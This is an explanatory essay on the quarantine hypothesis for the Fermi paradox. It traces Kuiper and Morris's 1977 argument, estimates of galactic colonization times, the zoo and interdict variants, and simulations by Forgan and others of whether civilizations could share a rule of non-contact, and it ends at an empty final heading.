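# The quarantine hypothesis: Kuiper and Morris on why aliens might isolate Earth

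## The 1977 argument: an empty galaxy or a colonized one

The quarantine hypothesis holds that advanced extraterrestrial civilizations know about Earth and withhold contact until humanity has matured past some threshold. It is one of many proposed explanations for why humans have found no sign of anyone else in the galaxy. The radio astronomers Kuiper and Morris gave a reason for the threshold in *Searching for Extraterrestrial Civilizations* (*Science*, 1977). They thought full contact with a superior civilization would end humanity's own development. Aliens who keep their distance were already familiar from science fiction, and another radio astronomer, John Ball, had published a similar "zoo hypothesis" in 1973. The physicist and novelist David Brin, in *Xenology*, used "quarantine" for the variant in which extraterrestrials wait for humanity to mature socially.

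Kuiper and Morris were mainly concerned with how to plan a search for other civilizations. They present quarantine as one possible explanation for a search that finds nothing, and this explanation depends on an earlier argument about how long it takes to colonize a galaxy.

### The Fermi paradox and the searches of the 1970s

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between reasons to expect many technological civilizations and the absence of any sign of them. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "Where is everybody?" during a conversation at Los Alamos in 1950. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, credits David Viewing with first making the paradox explicit, in 1975. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Fermi Question* (2015), the phrase "Fermi paradox" first appeared in print in 1977, the year Kuiper and Morris published their article.

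Michael Hart stated the problem most bluntly, also in 1975. He began from what he called Fact A, that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now. Freitas (1983), in *Extraterrestrial Intelligence in the Solar System*, lists the explanations that Hart considered and rejected: space travel is infeasible, extraterrestrials choose not to explore or colonize, they are still on their way, or they came in the past. Hart therefore concluded that other civilizations do not exist. Freitas replied that Fact A is itself an assumption, because nobody had examined the Solar System closely enough to rule out small alien machines.

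Radio astronomers had meanwhile begun the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), chiefly by listening for artificial signals. Oliver, in *The Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, described a "quiet revolution" in which scientists had come to accept the once-rejected idea of a universe filled with intelligent life. Carl Sagan and Frank Drake, writing in Scientific American's *The Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* in May 1975, thought the odds of locating another civilization called for "a substantial effort". The efforts under way were modest by that standard. Science News' *Six Searches for Extraterrestrial Civilizations* (1976) covered the field in two pages, and *Microwave Searches in the U.S.A. and Canada* (Zuckerman and Tarter, 1980) describes a programme that borrowed an existing 91-metre telescope and pointed it at stars within about 80 light years of the Sun.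 Such equipment had a limited ability to detect signals broadcast in all directions. A larger collecting area would help, and planners were considering large and expensive arrays of antennas.

Whether such an array is worth building depends on what we expect other civilizations to be doing. NASA's 1977 report on SETI, edited by Morrison, Billingham and Wolfe, took what Ball (1985), in *Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, later called the "official" view. On this view, other civilizations are either at about our level and might like to talk, or more advanced and trying to attract our attention. Kuiper and Morris doubted that these assumptions were justified.

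### Travel at a tenth of the speed of light

Kuiper and Morris start from the principle that a search plan should make as few assumptions as possible. One assumption they thought planners should drop is that civilizations stay at home. If none of them travel between the stars, they can make contact only by radio, and listening is the natural strategy. If some do travel, the absence of visitors is also evidence.

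Kuiper and Morris argued that nuclear fusion, as then understood, could drive a ship at a tenth of the speed of light. They held that it is unwarranted to assume no civilization would build such ships, which is much easier to defend than the claim that all would. They added that humans might attempt interstellar travel within the next few centuries, and that if technological growth continues and no extraterrestrials interfere, humanity will most likely explore and colonize its part of the galaxy. Anyone who expects this of humans needs a reason to think that no other civilization would do the same.

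The rest of the argument is a comparison of time scales. The galaxy's disc is roughly 100,000 light years across, so a ship at 0.1c crosses it in a million years. Colonists would take longer, since they would have to settle and build up industry before launching new ships. In his 1983 review of the debate, *The 'Great Silence'*, Brin reports a calculation that puts the effective speed of expansion, including pauses for settlement, at about 0.016c, which gives a crossing time of a little over six million years. He also gives a figure of 60 million years for populating the galaxy with ships that travel below 0.1c and cover less than 5 parsecs (about 16 light years) at a time. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because 60 million years implies an average advance of less than 0.002c, but both are short compared with the age of the Earth.

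Other estimates are similar. Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, estimates that colonizing the galaxy would take between 1 million and 100 million years. Frank Tipler, who in 1980 extended Hart's argument to self-replicating machines, allowed up to 300 million years for probes no faster than existing spacecraft. The Earth, by comparison, is about 4.5 billion years old. Crawford gives the average age of rocky planets in the galaxy as about 7 billion years, so civilizations elsewhere would have an average head start of 2.5 billion years if they take as long to evolve as ours did. Ćirković, using a median age of 6.4 billion years, calculates a head start of 1.9 billion years, with an uncertainty of 0.7 billion.

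The speed of 0.1c comes from Kuiper and Morris, and the million-year crossing time follows from it. The 0.016c figure, Ćirković's range and the ages of planets come from later work. The planetary ages strengthen the argument considerably. In 1977 astronomers had not confirmed any planets around other ordinary stars, so they could not say how much older than the Earth a typical one was.

Kuiper and Morris concluded from this comparison that the galaxy is either essentially empty of technological civilizations or extensively colonized. A rough calculation shows why they excluded a partly colonized galaxy. Suppose that some civilization began to expand at a random moment in the last 2.5 billion years. If filling the galaxy takes six million years, the chance that the process is still going on today is about 0.24 per cent. With 60 million years it is 2.4 per cent, and with Tipler's 300 million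 it is 12 per cent. The conclusion therefore holds even if the estimated speed is quite wrong, though not if it is wrong by any amount. Brin mentions suggestions that a species might need up to two billion years, in which case the colonists could easily still be spreading. He replies that the galaxy's rotation carries settled stars around and spreads them out, which cuts even this time to about 500 million years.

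### What a failed search would mean

If the galaxy is empty, listening is a waste of time. If it is colonized, Kuiper and Morris thought that listening could succeed where someone has aimed a signal at the Earth or at an alien station within the Solar System. They then asked what astronomers could conclude from hearing nothing, and allowed three possibilities:

- The galaxy contains no technological civilizations more advanced than ours.
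- Such civilizations exist, but for some reason that humans do not yet understand they cannot colonize other stars.
- Such civilizations exist and are not attempting overt contact with us, and if they talk among themselves they do not code their messages in a simple way.

They regarded it as "rather premature" to plan a high-cost array on the strength of either possibility in which advanced civilizations exist.

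The quarantine hypothesis assumes that civilizations have colonized the galaxy but avoid overt contact with us. Such civilizations can hardly have overlooked the Earth. They have had the means to reach it for millions of years, so their absence from view looks deliberate and calls for a motive. That motive need not concern our welfare. Ball's 1985 list of possible answers includes civilizations that know we are here and do not care, and Freitas thought that alien probes would probably just ignore us. Such indifference would leave the radio sky as quiet as quarantine would. The quarantine hypothesis therefore needs a further claim about what extraterrestrials want from us, which does not follow from the argument about travel times.

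Hart had considered, among other things, that extraterrestrials might choose not to colonize. Kuiper and Morris's list includes civilizations that cannot expand and civilizations that have expanded and keep quiet, but it omits those that could expand but do so only a little, and those that expand and then die back. They thought the comparison of time scales had excluded these cases, but it is not obvious that it does.

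### Must the galaxy be empty or full?

The simplest reason to doubt that aliens would colonize the galaxy is the energy required. Frank Drake, a pioneer of radio searches, calculated that colonizing other stars takes at least ten million times as much energy as colonizing within a planet, and offered this as a possible explanation of the Fermi paradox. His calculation counts against emigration as a cure for overpopulation, which was his target, but much less against explorers, refugees or small machines. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, argue that a civilization that keeps expanding exponentially may exhaust its resources and collapse, so the ones that last may be those that stopped expanding. Freitas similarly suggested that the most rapacious civilizations destroy themselves before they can affect anyone else.

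The difficulty with all of these proposals is that one civilization that keeps expanding is enough to fill the galaxy. Kuiper and Morris needed only "at least some" travellers, and even a strong tendency to stay at home does not rule out a single exception.

The exception is easier to imagine with machines. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, distinguishes a species that gradually settles hospitable worlds from self-replicating probes, which need only raw materials. Kipping's model extends the problem from the galaxy to the universe. Each galaxy has a small, constant chance per unit of time of producing a self-propagating wave of some kind, which then spreads outwards at a fixed speed while the universe expands. The fraction of galaxies overtaken is 1 − e^(−X), where X is the average number of waves, from inside or outside a galaxy, that would have reached it by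 now. At 0.1c, the speed that Kuiper and Morris used, and with the earliest waves starting 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, at least half of all galaxies have been overtaken by today if waves arise more often than about once per million galaxies. For waves close to the speed of light, once per billion galaxies is enough, because the volume a wave can reach grows as the cube of its speed.

Kipping's model extends "empty or full", but it assumes the point at issue, that a galaxy stays transformed forever once a wave has reached it. Real settlements might fail, and Brin considered what happens when colonies behind the advancing frontier use up their planets and die. The number of living settlements then grows with the area of the frontier instead of the volume behind it. Once the frontier has reached the upper and lower faces of the galactic disc, the number grows only with the frontier's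 length. Brin compares the result to a ring of burning grass that spreads outwards and goes out. Planets behind the frontier recover, and later waves may settle them again.

Expansion can also leave regions empty without anyone dying. In the percolation models that Kipping reviews, which go back to Geoffrey Landis in 1998, some colonies establish new ones and others never do. If enough colonies never expand, they can enclose large regions that no settler enters, and the Sun may lie in one of them.

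Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, combine several of these effects in one model. Settlers launch probes of limited speed and range towards nearby systems that they can settle, while drifting stars carry settlements with them. Hart's claim that a settlement front should cross the whole galaxy holds up well, as Nautilus' *Galactic Settlement and the Fermi Paradox* explains, and the movement of the stars helps the front spread. This result favours Kuiper and Morris, but another does not. When settlements have finite lifetimes, the galaxy settles into a steady state in which only a fraction of the suitable planets is occupied at any time, and some of these steady states are consistent with what we see from Earth. In such a galaxy, we see no settlers because we live in a gap, not because they are hiding, and if settlers were here long enough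 ago, the geological record may no longer show it.

How likely is a partly filled galaxy? Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, borrow a thought experiment from the physicist Edwin Jaynes. Someone adds an unknown compound to a long row of beakers of water. One should expect it to dissolve in nearly all of them or in nearly none, because for it to dissolve in half, the conditions in the room would have to sit exactly at the tipping point. For the galaxy, they imagine a fixed number of places that a technological species could occupy. Let r be the rate at which an empty place fills, divided by the rate at which an occupied place falls vacant. In equilibrium the occupied fraction is

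F = r / (1 + r).

With r at 15 the galaxy is about 94 per cent full, and with r at 0.01 it is about 1 per cent full. For the galaxy to be between 10 and 90 per cent full, r must lie between 1/9 and 9. The value of r is uncertain by many powers of ten. If it could fall anywhere from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, with each power of ten equally likely, the chance of its lying between 1/9 and 9 is just under one in ten.

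This supports "empty or full" better than the comparison of time scales alone, because it allows for settlements that die out. It also makes the conclusion probabilistic, and the probability depends on the prior chosen for r. Kipping and Lewis use the result to argue against a crowded galaxy. They find no evidence of one in the sky, point out that Earth lacked even multicellular life for most of its history, and dismiss the zoo hypothesis as contrived.

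A gap in a settled galaxy also has to last. If settlers reach empty systems at a steady rate, the chance that any one system has stayed empty falls exponentially with time, so a gap of a million years is far more plausible than one of four billion. Crawford bases his argument on the longer period. If anyone had taken over the Earth for their own purposes, we would not be here with our evolutionary history intact, and he finds it odd, if civilizations have been common, that life on this planet has gone billions of years without obvious interference. This argues against a lasting occupation, but not against a brief visit in the remote past. Crawford and Dirk Schulze-Makuch call their version of the 1977 choice "the zoo hypothesis or nothing", meaning that either technological civilizations have been very rare throughout the history of the galaxy, or they are deliberately hiding from us.

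## Why an advanced community would leave Earth alone

If civilizations have colonized the galaxy and know about the Earth, something must keep them silent. Kuiper and Morris proposed that it is self-interest. They argued that travellers who can cross interstellar space need nothing material from us, so a young civilization can offer them only knowledge they do not already have. If they shared their own knowledge, we would stop producing ours, so they would wait until contact no longer had that effect.

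### What Earth has to offer

The claim about materials is easy to defend. Drake (1985) calculated that accelerating one kilogram to a tenth of the speed of light takes about 4 × 10¹⁴ joules, or roughly 110 million kilowatt-hours, not counting the energy needed to brake. Nobody would use that much energy to ship home metals or water that can be found around countless uninhabited stars. Settlers wouldn't need Earth itself either, since a stable star with an asteroid belt would do, as Brin remarks in *Xenology*. Information, unlike materials, can be sent between stars by radio with very little energy.

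Kuiper and Morris's more original claim is that "complete contact with a superior civilization" would "abort" our further development. Ball quotes the passage in his 1985 article. They meant contact in which the aliens share all their knowledge with us. Freitas also quotes them as saying that early contact would risk "extinguishing the only resource on this planet that could be of any value" to the visitors. That resource is our ability to discover things for ourselves. A physicist who could look up the final theory of matter would have little reason to spend thirty years on a rival one, so both sides would lose whatever the physicist would have discovered, including things the aliens had missed.

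Brin retells the argument in terms of a galactic radio club. Beginners who join too early become consumers of information instead of providers, and the club loses the unique experience they would have contributed.

This motive would lead a selfish community to wait as readily as a benevolent one, and a few thousand years is a short wait for a community millions of years ahead of us. Ball thought the arrangement would suit us as well. He wrote that he would rather do research than be a "perpetual pupil" of civilizations that already know almost everything, because absorbing knowledge is less satisfying than creating it.

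By waiting, the community risks letting the young civilization destroy itself. If that risk were 1 per cent per century, the civilization would have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years but only a 37 per cent chance of lasting ten thousand. A community that valued our future discoveries would then have a selfish reason to step in. In *What Role Will Extraterrestrials Play In Humanity's Future?* (1986), Tough imagined observers of this kind, who watch unobtrusively but might intervene at once to prevent a nuclear holocaust. He put the chance of contact or interaction within the next 30 years at about one in four.

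### Where the threshold lies

Kuiper and Morris do not use the word "quarantine" in the summary of their article, which refers only to civilizations "not attempting overt contact". The word is also absent from the passages that Ball and Freitas quote. Freitas describes Kuiper and Morris's threshold as intellectual, but the quoted passages contain no measure of it.

The argument implies that a civilization is below the threshold if receiving the aliens' knowledge would end its own discoveries, and above it if it could receive that knowledge and still contribute something new. Later authors have proposed more concrete milestones. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011) mentions the discovery of light-speed travel, the start of deliberate broadcasting to the stars, sustainable development and international unity. Freitas imagined aliens who refuse to speak to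 beings that occupy only one planet. These are tests of ability or good behaviour, and it is hard to see how they bear on the loss of independent discovery. A peaceful and united humanity might be safer to talk to, but receiving the results of a million years of alien science would overwhelm its own research just as much.

The threshold may also move further away as we advance. If knowledge grows without limit, a community a million years ahead of us will still be far ahead when we have matured. If there is a limit to what can be known, we may eventually catch up, but mostly by rediscovering what the aliens already knew, so they will have gained little by waiting.

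One way out is to suppose that physics can be completed but other kinds of knowledge cannot. A civilization that had completed its own physics would lose little by reading someone else's, and it would still have a history, arts and habits of thought that nobody else could have produced. This fits Brin's phrase about unique experience, but it also weakens the reason for ending the silence, because aliens could learn a good deal of our history and art by watching. Deardorff, Haisch and colleagues suggest in *Inflation-Theory Implications for Extraterrestrial Visitation* (2005) that advanced civilizations may value knowledge from "uncontaminated species" more than conversation with them. (They also argue that some UFO reports are evidence of such visitors.) Observers with that preference would have no reason to reveal themselves when we matured. The quarantine would end only if a mature humanity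 could give them something as a partner that they could not get by watching.

### Zoos, interdicts and quarantines

The idea that aliens stay away for the sake of our development is older than the search for their signals. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian pioneer of rocketry, wrote in the early 1930s that advanced beings had not visited because they considered humanity unready. *The Prime Directive* (Michaud 2015) recounts that in Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* (1937), superior beings hide from "pre-utopian" peoples so that those peoples will keep their independence of mind. Kuiper and Morris gave a similar reason forty years later, but their aliens want the results of that independence, whereas Stapledon's act for the good of the less advanced peoples.

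Ball's zoo hypothesis of 1973 is less specific about motive. It proposes that extraterrestrials have set Earth aside as a wilderness area or zoo, and that in a perfect zoo the animals do not know they have keepers. The keepers may be a single species or some galactic authority, as *Aliens on Earth. Are reports of close encounters correct?* (2012) points out, and in weaker variants a few alien scientists study us or occasionally dabble in our affairs. Ball also considered a darker "laboratory" version, in which we are the experiment. By 1985 he considered any version with dabbling to be outside science, because nobody could trust an experiment that aliens might be altering.

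Martyn Fogg's interdict hypothesis of 1987 is mainly about how a rule of non-contact could become general. Fogg simulated the spread of the first civilizations and concluded that they would probably have filled the galaxy before the Solar System formed. Once there is nowhere left to expand, civilizations that have been neighbours for a very long time can settle on common rules. By then, knowledge is the main thing they want from one another, and they agree to keep planets with native life off limits. Ćirković describes the result as a uniform policy towards newcomers to the "Galactic Club", an imagined association of advanced civilizations, and notes that its members must also hide any visible sign of themselves.

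Brin used quarantine as a heading for all deliberate avoidance, which covers several motives. Benevolent species might leave "nursery worlds" fallow so that new intelligence can evolve on them. Observers might be waiting for us to mature socially. Or they might have isolated us because we are dangerous, or perhaps infected.

| Version | Motive | Who enforces it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
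| Kuiper and Morris, 1977 | To keep a source of new knowledge | Any colonists who want that knowledge | Our passing the contact threshold |
| Ball's zoo, 1973 | Study or preservation | One species or a galactic authority | Nothing in particular |
| Fogg's interdict, 1987 | To protect living planets as sources of knowledge | Settled civilizations, by common policy | Our joining the Galactic Club |
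| Brin: fallow worlds | To let intelligence evolve | Benevolent species | The rise of a new intelligence |
| Brin: immaturity | To let us grow up socially | Observers | Social maturity |
| Brin: danger or infection | To protect everyone else | Our neighbours | Our becoming harmless |

The last column shows how Kuiper and Morris differ from Ball. A quarantine for immaturity ends when we mature, whereas a zoo need never end, because its keepers want the animals to stay wild. Later authors do not always separate the two. *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (2015), for example, gives the same rationale for both the zoo and the interdict, which is that a Galactic Club will contact us only once we have met some condition. If we were isolated because we are dangerous, growing more capable could make our position worse.

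The versions also explain different periods. The knowledge argument gives a reason not to contact a civilization, and human civilization is only a few thousand years old. The Earth has been available for settlement for billions of years, and for nearly all of that time it had no inhabitants whose discoveries a visitor could spoil. Kuiper and Morris's argument doesn't cover that earlier period, but Fogg's or Brin's can. In *Xenology*, Brin estimates that a nursery world needs about three billion years to reach the complexity that makes intelligence feasible, after which it might produce a new intelligent species within some 65 million years of a catastrophe. Resident colonists would probably prevent this. A community that wanted new minds to learn from would therefore have to protect promising planets long before intelligent life appeared on them.

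### Would they care what we know?

Ball called indifference to us "a likely but a very unpopular answer", because people like to feel important. *A Critical Review on the Assumptions of SETI* (2019) compares our position beside a civilization at least a million years ahead of us to that of an ant crossing the road in front of a pedestrian. In *On the Detectivity of Advanced Galactic Civilizations* (1973), Sagan suggested that civilizations substantially ahead of us would have little interest in talking to us. If this "communication horizon" lies about a thousand years in our future, we could communicate with only about one in ten thousand of the galaxy's technical civilizations, and the nearest of these is about 10,000 light years away. In a colonized galaxy, the typical head start is hundreds of millions of years or more, far longer than either the thousand or the million years in these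 estimates.

The value of our discoveries is doubtful for the same reason. *A biotic cosmos demystified?* (2011) states that ancient and sophisticated civilizations "would be unlikely to learn anything from us". It instead treats a living planet as a nursery for recruiting colonists and a source of biological innovation, which would give visitors a reason to value the Earth even if they did not value human thought.

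Some humans study ants, and a few curious alien specialists would likewise be enough for aliens to watch us. Those few could not keep all the others away, but nobody would have to if the others were indifferent. Whoever sent Freitas's passing probes, for example, would have no reason to announce their arrival or ask our permission to proceed. Indifference therefore requires fewer assumptions about what aliens want than quarantine does.

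Indifference accounts for the silence only if the visitors use very little. Indifferent settlers would have taken over the Solar System as readily as an empty one, and they have not. Ball similarly argued that if anyone could easily destroy us, our survival means that either we are worth more to them alive or we are not much in their way. Indifference explains well why passing probes would leave Earth alone, but not why large-scale colonizers would. Because Kuiper and Morris were concerned with an extensively colonized galaxy, their premises still require some motive for restraint, though it need not be an interest in our ideas.

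### Would contact stop us thinking?

Freitas was unimpressed by the danger of contact and treated culture shock as an old notion from science fiction. The idea may still be right, though its familiarity from novels is not evidence for it. Ball raised a more substantial doubt. He accepted that contact between cultures often destroys the lesser one, but argued that this happens only when the two are of similar developmental age and can exchange memes, the units of culture that people copy from one another. Perhaps no civilization in the galaxy is similar enough to ours for that.

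This is hard to reconcile with Ball's remarks about the perpetual pupil in the same article. If the aliens are too far ahead for us to understand their ideas, an open library of their science would do us no more harm than a human library does to ants. The knowledge argument holds only if the aliens are so far ahead that we could never reach the frontier of their knowledge, yet close enough to teach us.

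Ordinary education is also a reason to be cautious about Kuiper and Morris's worry. Research students absorb centuries of other people's results and still discover something new, because they can reach the frontier in a few years of study. The worry becomes serious only if reaching the frontier takes longer than a lifetime, or if our teachers always get to the next result before us. Outside ideas also have mixed effects on whole societies. Michaud notes that many outside forces, including religions from the Middle East, shaped what we call Western civilization, while others see Westernization as a threat they must resist.

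### Human precedents

Drake thought that human history gives no support to an ethic against intervening in other civilizations, and he saw no evidence that we would adopt one if we were colonizing the stars. He listed Ball's zoo hypothesis separately and found no direct evidence for it either. His objection is fair against benevolent versions of quarantine, but it is weaker against Kuiper and Morris, whose aliens hold back out of self-interest. Humans sometimes do this too. For example, space agencies sterilize spacecraft bound for Mars partly so that bacteria from Earth will not spoil the search for Martian life.

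Drake's generalization has at least one modern exception. Peru's policy, as Michaud described it in 2015, was to avoid contact with isolated tribes in the Amazon and keep intruders out of their reserves. The policy was hard to enforce. Tour operators sold tickets for "human safaris", some members of one tribe let themselves be seen from the river, and others raided a village for supplies and killed two people. The government then planned more patrols and a form of "controlled contact", which would begin only if the tribespeople showed that they wanted to talk. Two anthropologists argued that well-designed contact could be quite safe, but another group called that idea dangerous and misleading.

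Peru's rule shows that a powerful society can adopt a policy of non-contact, a possibility Drake did not allow for. But the rule exists to protect the tribes, so it is not an example of a state isolating people in order to profit later from their discoveries. The tribes could also see that there were outsiders to approach, whereas we would have to meet the aliens' standard of maturity without knowing that anyone was judging us.

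### Why not a short message?

Kuiper and Morris warn about complete contact. A simple greeting or a conversation about music would not transfer a civilization's store of knowledge. Their argument therefore gives aliens a good reason to withhold what they know, but a much weaker reason to hide their existence.

*Counting on Beauty* (2008) describes such an intermediate policy. It takes up Guillermo Lemarchand's idea of a *Lex Galactica*, a code of conduct between civilizations, and calls the result a "galactic quarantine". Under this code, advanced extraterrestrials would tell young civilizations very little about science and technology, for fear of giving them the means to destroy themselves, but could share more with more advanced ones. They would also need to know a civilization's stage of development to send it a suitable message, and our stray radio and television signals have reached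 only relatively nearby stars. That limit would not explain the silence of a community already watching from inside the Solar System.

A defender of total silence can reply that we would learn a lot just from knowing that aliens exist. We would know that technological civilizations can survive for millions of years and that interstellar travel is possible, and engineers work differently on a problem once they know that someone has solved it. Stapledon's superior beings hid for a related reason. After a greeting, we would also ask questions, and each answer would make it harder for the aliens to refuse the next one. These are reasonable grounds for caution, but they add to the 1977 argument the premise that merely learning of a superior civilization would do much of the damage of being taught by it.

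Kuiper and Morris do not seem to have insisted that an advanced community would leave Earth alone, since they allowed that someone in a colonized galaxy might be signalling to Earth on purpose. They thought an existing antenna could probably pick up such a signal.

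## Could every civilization keep the same rule?

Kuiper and Morris explained why a civilization that wants new ideas might leave us alone. Their explanation covers a whole colonized galaxy only if every civilization in it wants new ideas, or if those that do can restrain the rest. Writers on the Fermi paradox use the term "uniformity of motive" for the assumption that every civilization able to reach or signal Earth keeps the same rule of non-contact. Forgan (2016) points out in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* that a single message or spacecraft would break the rule.

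### One dissenter is enough

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of N civilizations has a 0.99 probability of complying with the rule, independently of the others. The probability that all of them comply is 0.99^N, which is about 0.37 for 100 civilizations and 0.00004 for 1,000. For 1,000 civilizations to have an even chance of unanimity, each would have to comply with probability 0.9993.

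N could be much larger than that. Crawford notes that on the most optimistic assumptions about life, one technological species arises in the galaxy every year, or about ten billion over the galaxy's history. Most of them might never travel, but anyone who believes in a crowded galaxy has to explain why a great many travellers would all keep the same rule.

Civilizations may also disagree internally, and if their factions can act alone, N is the number of factions rather than civilizations. *SETI in 2022* (2024) summarizes an argument by Lindsey, who notes that political scientists have criticized the assumption of a "unified rational actor" and thinks it equally unwarranted for extraterrestrials. In Stapledon's *Star Maker*, the planetary systems of a galaxy have given up war but still quarrel about policy. Some want to build a utopia, others to contact other galaxies, and others to pursue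 spiritual questions.

The calculation overstates the risk of failure by treating every breach as fatal. A dissenter's message has to reach us and we have to notice it, and nobody on Earth could have heard a radio message in 1800. The calculation also assumes that nobody enforces the rule, whereas civilizations that want our future discoveries have a reason to stop others from spoiling them. But each would bear only part of the loss, so one with a private reason to talk to us might still think it worthwhile.

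Enforcing the rule is also difficult. *Galactic 'Nature Preserves' over Deep Time* (Centauri Dreams, 2024) quotes an argument that newcomers must know a region is closed before they can respect the closure. Firing on approaching starships is a poor way to tell them and may start a war with a civilization that controls many star systems. A warning clear enough for every newcomer might also be visible to us.

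### How Webb and Ćirković judge the idea

Webb, in *If the Universe Is Teeming with Aliens* (2002; second edition 2015), reviews dozens of proposed answers to the Fermi paradox. He does not think the zoo hypothesis is illogical or especially improbable, but he finds it unsatisfying, partly because he sees no way to test it. His more serious objection is that one immature civilization could end the embargo by poking "its fingers through the bars of the cage". Keeping Earth undeveloped is also much easier than hiding all engineering and communication elsewhere in the galaxy, and he doubts that aliens would suspend all their activity for our sake. In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 258*), Webb adds that individuals in a very advanced civilization might command enough energy to make themselves visible across space, so the silence would require every individual to conform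 as well as every civilization.

Webb reaches a similar verdict on Fogg's interdict. He doubts that truly alien minds could understand one another well enough to agree on a common policy, and he thinks the speed of light would prevent them from maintaining it. The Sun moves relative to other stars as the galaxy rotates, so the Earth could drift from a region where civilizations strictly enforce the interdict into one where they have lost interest. Distant participants would not learn of the lapse for thousands of years.

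In these two entries Webb discusses Ball, Tsiolkovsky, James Deardorff and Fogg, but not Kuiper and Morris. He comes closest to their argument when he reports Fogg's similar view of the value of knowledge. He does not dispute that motive there, but he objects to the agreement among civilizations that Fogg bases on it. His own answer to the paradox is that there are no other civilizations.

Ćirković sorts the proposed answers by the assumption each gives up. One such assumption is "naive realism", the working belief that the world is much as we observe it. He calls answers "solipsist" if they give up this belief and hold that extraterrestrials are or have been nearby and we are wrong to think them absent. The zoo and interdict hypotheses belong to this class, along with alien UFOs and the idea that we live in a computer simulation. He includes the class mostly for logical completeness and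 calls it "a council of despair".

Ćirković also prefers explanations that need few independent causes, a principle he takes from Brin and calls non-exclusivity. A gamma-ray burst, an intense flash of radiation, might cause extinctions over a large part of the galaxy and so hold back many civilizations at once. Nuclear war is a poorer explanation, because every civilization would have to destroy itself separately. Ćirković thinks the zoo and interdict hypotheses have the same weakness, since they presume cultural uniformity on a huge scale. The simulation hypothesis satisfies the principle, because one designer could have left all the aliens out.

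In his 2009 discussion of these ideas, Ćirković credits Ball and Fogg and cites Deardorff on motives, but does not mention Kuiper and Morris. His book *The Great Silence* (2018) keeps the same scheme. According to CERN Courier's review, each family of solutions in the book comes from relaxing one philosophical assumption, and relaxing realism again gives the solipsist family. That family still includes the zoo and interdict hypotheses.

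Counting the causes an explanation requires is a fair way to test it, but the count depends on how civilizations came to share the rule. A thousand civilizations adopting it separately would require a thousand causes, but only one would be needed if they all inherited it from the same predecessor.

### A first civilization that sets the rules

The radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell suggested that the first advanced civilization might claim the galaxy and set the rules for everyone who came later. Under this hegemony, that civilization or its tradition would control how all later ones behave.

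Hair (2011), in *Temporal dispersion of the emergence of intelligence*, asked how long the first civilization might have been alone in the galaxy. He drew the arrival times of civilizations at random from a bell curve and measured the gap between the first two. In 100 runs the gap was up to 300 million years, according to Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*. Forgan repeated the exercise with 10,000 runs for each of five settings, using between 100 and 10,000 civilizations, a mean arrival time of 13 billion years and standard deviations from 650 million to 1.5 billion years. In one setting the longest gap was about 2 billion years. Both figures are maxima, so a typical first civilization would have been alone for less time, but even a few million years would let its signals cross the galaxy many times.

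Forgan's objection was that Hair had left out distance. He placed the civilizations at random in a ring between 7 and 9 kiloparsecs from the galactic centre (roughly 23,000 to 29,000 light years), and for each one and its successor calculated

H = c²T² − d²,

where T is the time between their arrivals, d is the distance between them and c is the speed of light. If H is negative, the earlier civilization's signal cannot arrive before the later one has built its first radio telescope. The newcomer will then have formed its own customs without outside influence. H swung back and forth between positive and negative values, so the "chain of culture" kept breaking.

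Forgan found the same result in more detailed simulations, which generated stars, planets and life from statistical distributions. When complex life was rare, the gaps between civilizations reached about 300 million years, but the chain still broke at least once in each of 30 runs. When it was common, the next civilization typically appeared within a million years, and H was negative for most of the galaxy's history.

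This is a severe test because each civilization has to pass the rule to the next one to arise. The chain counts as broken if two successive civilizations arise 10,000 years apart on opposite sides of the ring, even if both received broadcasts from the same ancient civilization. Forgan accepts that a very long-lived early civilization could repair the chain, but he thinks such a civilization is improbable.

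### One club or several cliques

In his 2016 model, Forgan looks for groups of civilizations instead of a chain. The civilizations occupy a wider ring, from 6 to 10 kiloparsecs, and emerge at a mean time of 5 billion years. The first to emerge leads a group. Later civilizations join if the leader's signal could have reached them before they emerged, and if both sides survive long enough to communicate. The earliest civilization not in that group then leads a second one, and so on until every civilization has been placed. Forgan ran the model 30 times for each setting.

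He began with civilizations that last about 100,000 years. When their arrival times had a standard deviation of only 1 million years, the number of groups levelled off at about three once there were more than 1,000 civilizations. When the standard deviation was 100 million years, every civilization remained its own group until there were more than 300. He then fixed the number of civilizations at 500 and varied their lifetimes. A single "Galactic Club" formed only if the mean lifetime exceeded about 250,000 years. In his conclusion, he sets a stricter condition for a single club, that all civilizations last much longer than a million years and arrive quite close together in time. Otherwise the galaxy contains several "Galactic Cliques".

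In Hair's argument, a shared rule is more likely when civilizations arrive far apart, because the first gets a long head start, whereas in Forgan's model it is more likely when they arrive close together. The difference comes from how long civilizations last, since a head start helps only if the first civilization survives until others arrive. If 500 civilizations arrive over 400 million years, a new one appears about every 800,000 years, and one that lasts 100,000 years has usually died out before the next appears.

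Kuiper and Morris's colonizers would have to last the million years or more they take to fill the galaxy, and Forgan's single club also requires long lifetimes. His ring is 20 kiloparsecs across, or about 65,000 light years. If the first civilization never stopped transmitting, its signals would reach every newcomer that arose more than 65,000 years after it. Forgan nevertheless concludes that one ancient, long-lived civilization would fail to unite the galaxy. He tested this by combining a low average lifetime with a wide spread of lifetimes, which does not ensure that the first civilization is the one that survives.

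Forgan's model does not rule out Bracewell's proposal, but it also does not show that other civilizations would obey the first one. Belonging to a group means only that a civilization could have heard from the group's leader. Forgan notes that a group's customs may change as new members join, and that a group which once respected a treaty may later abandon it. Separate groups might also agree on a rule after they meet. If a uniform rule does exist, he thinks some groups most likely imposed it on others by political or military means.

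Unanimity is much easier with fewer independent groups. With three groups instead of 1,000 civilizations, the illustrative probability that all comply rises from 0.00004 to 0.97. The higher figure assumes each group can control its own members across thousands of light years.

### Earth before humans

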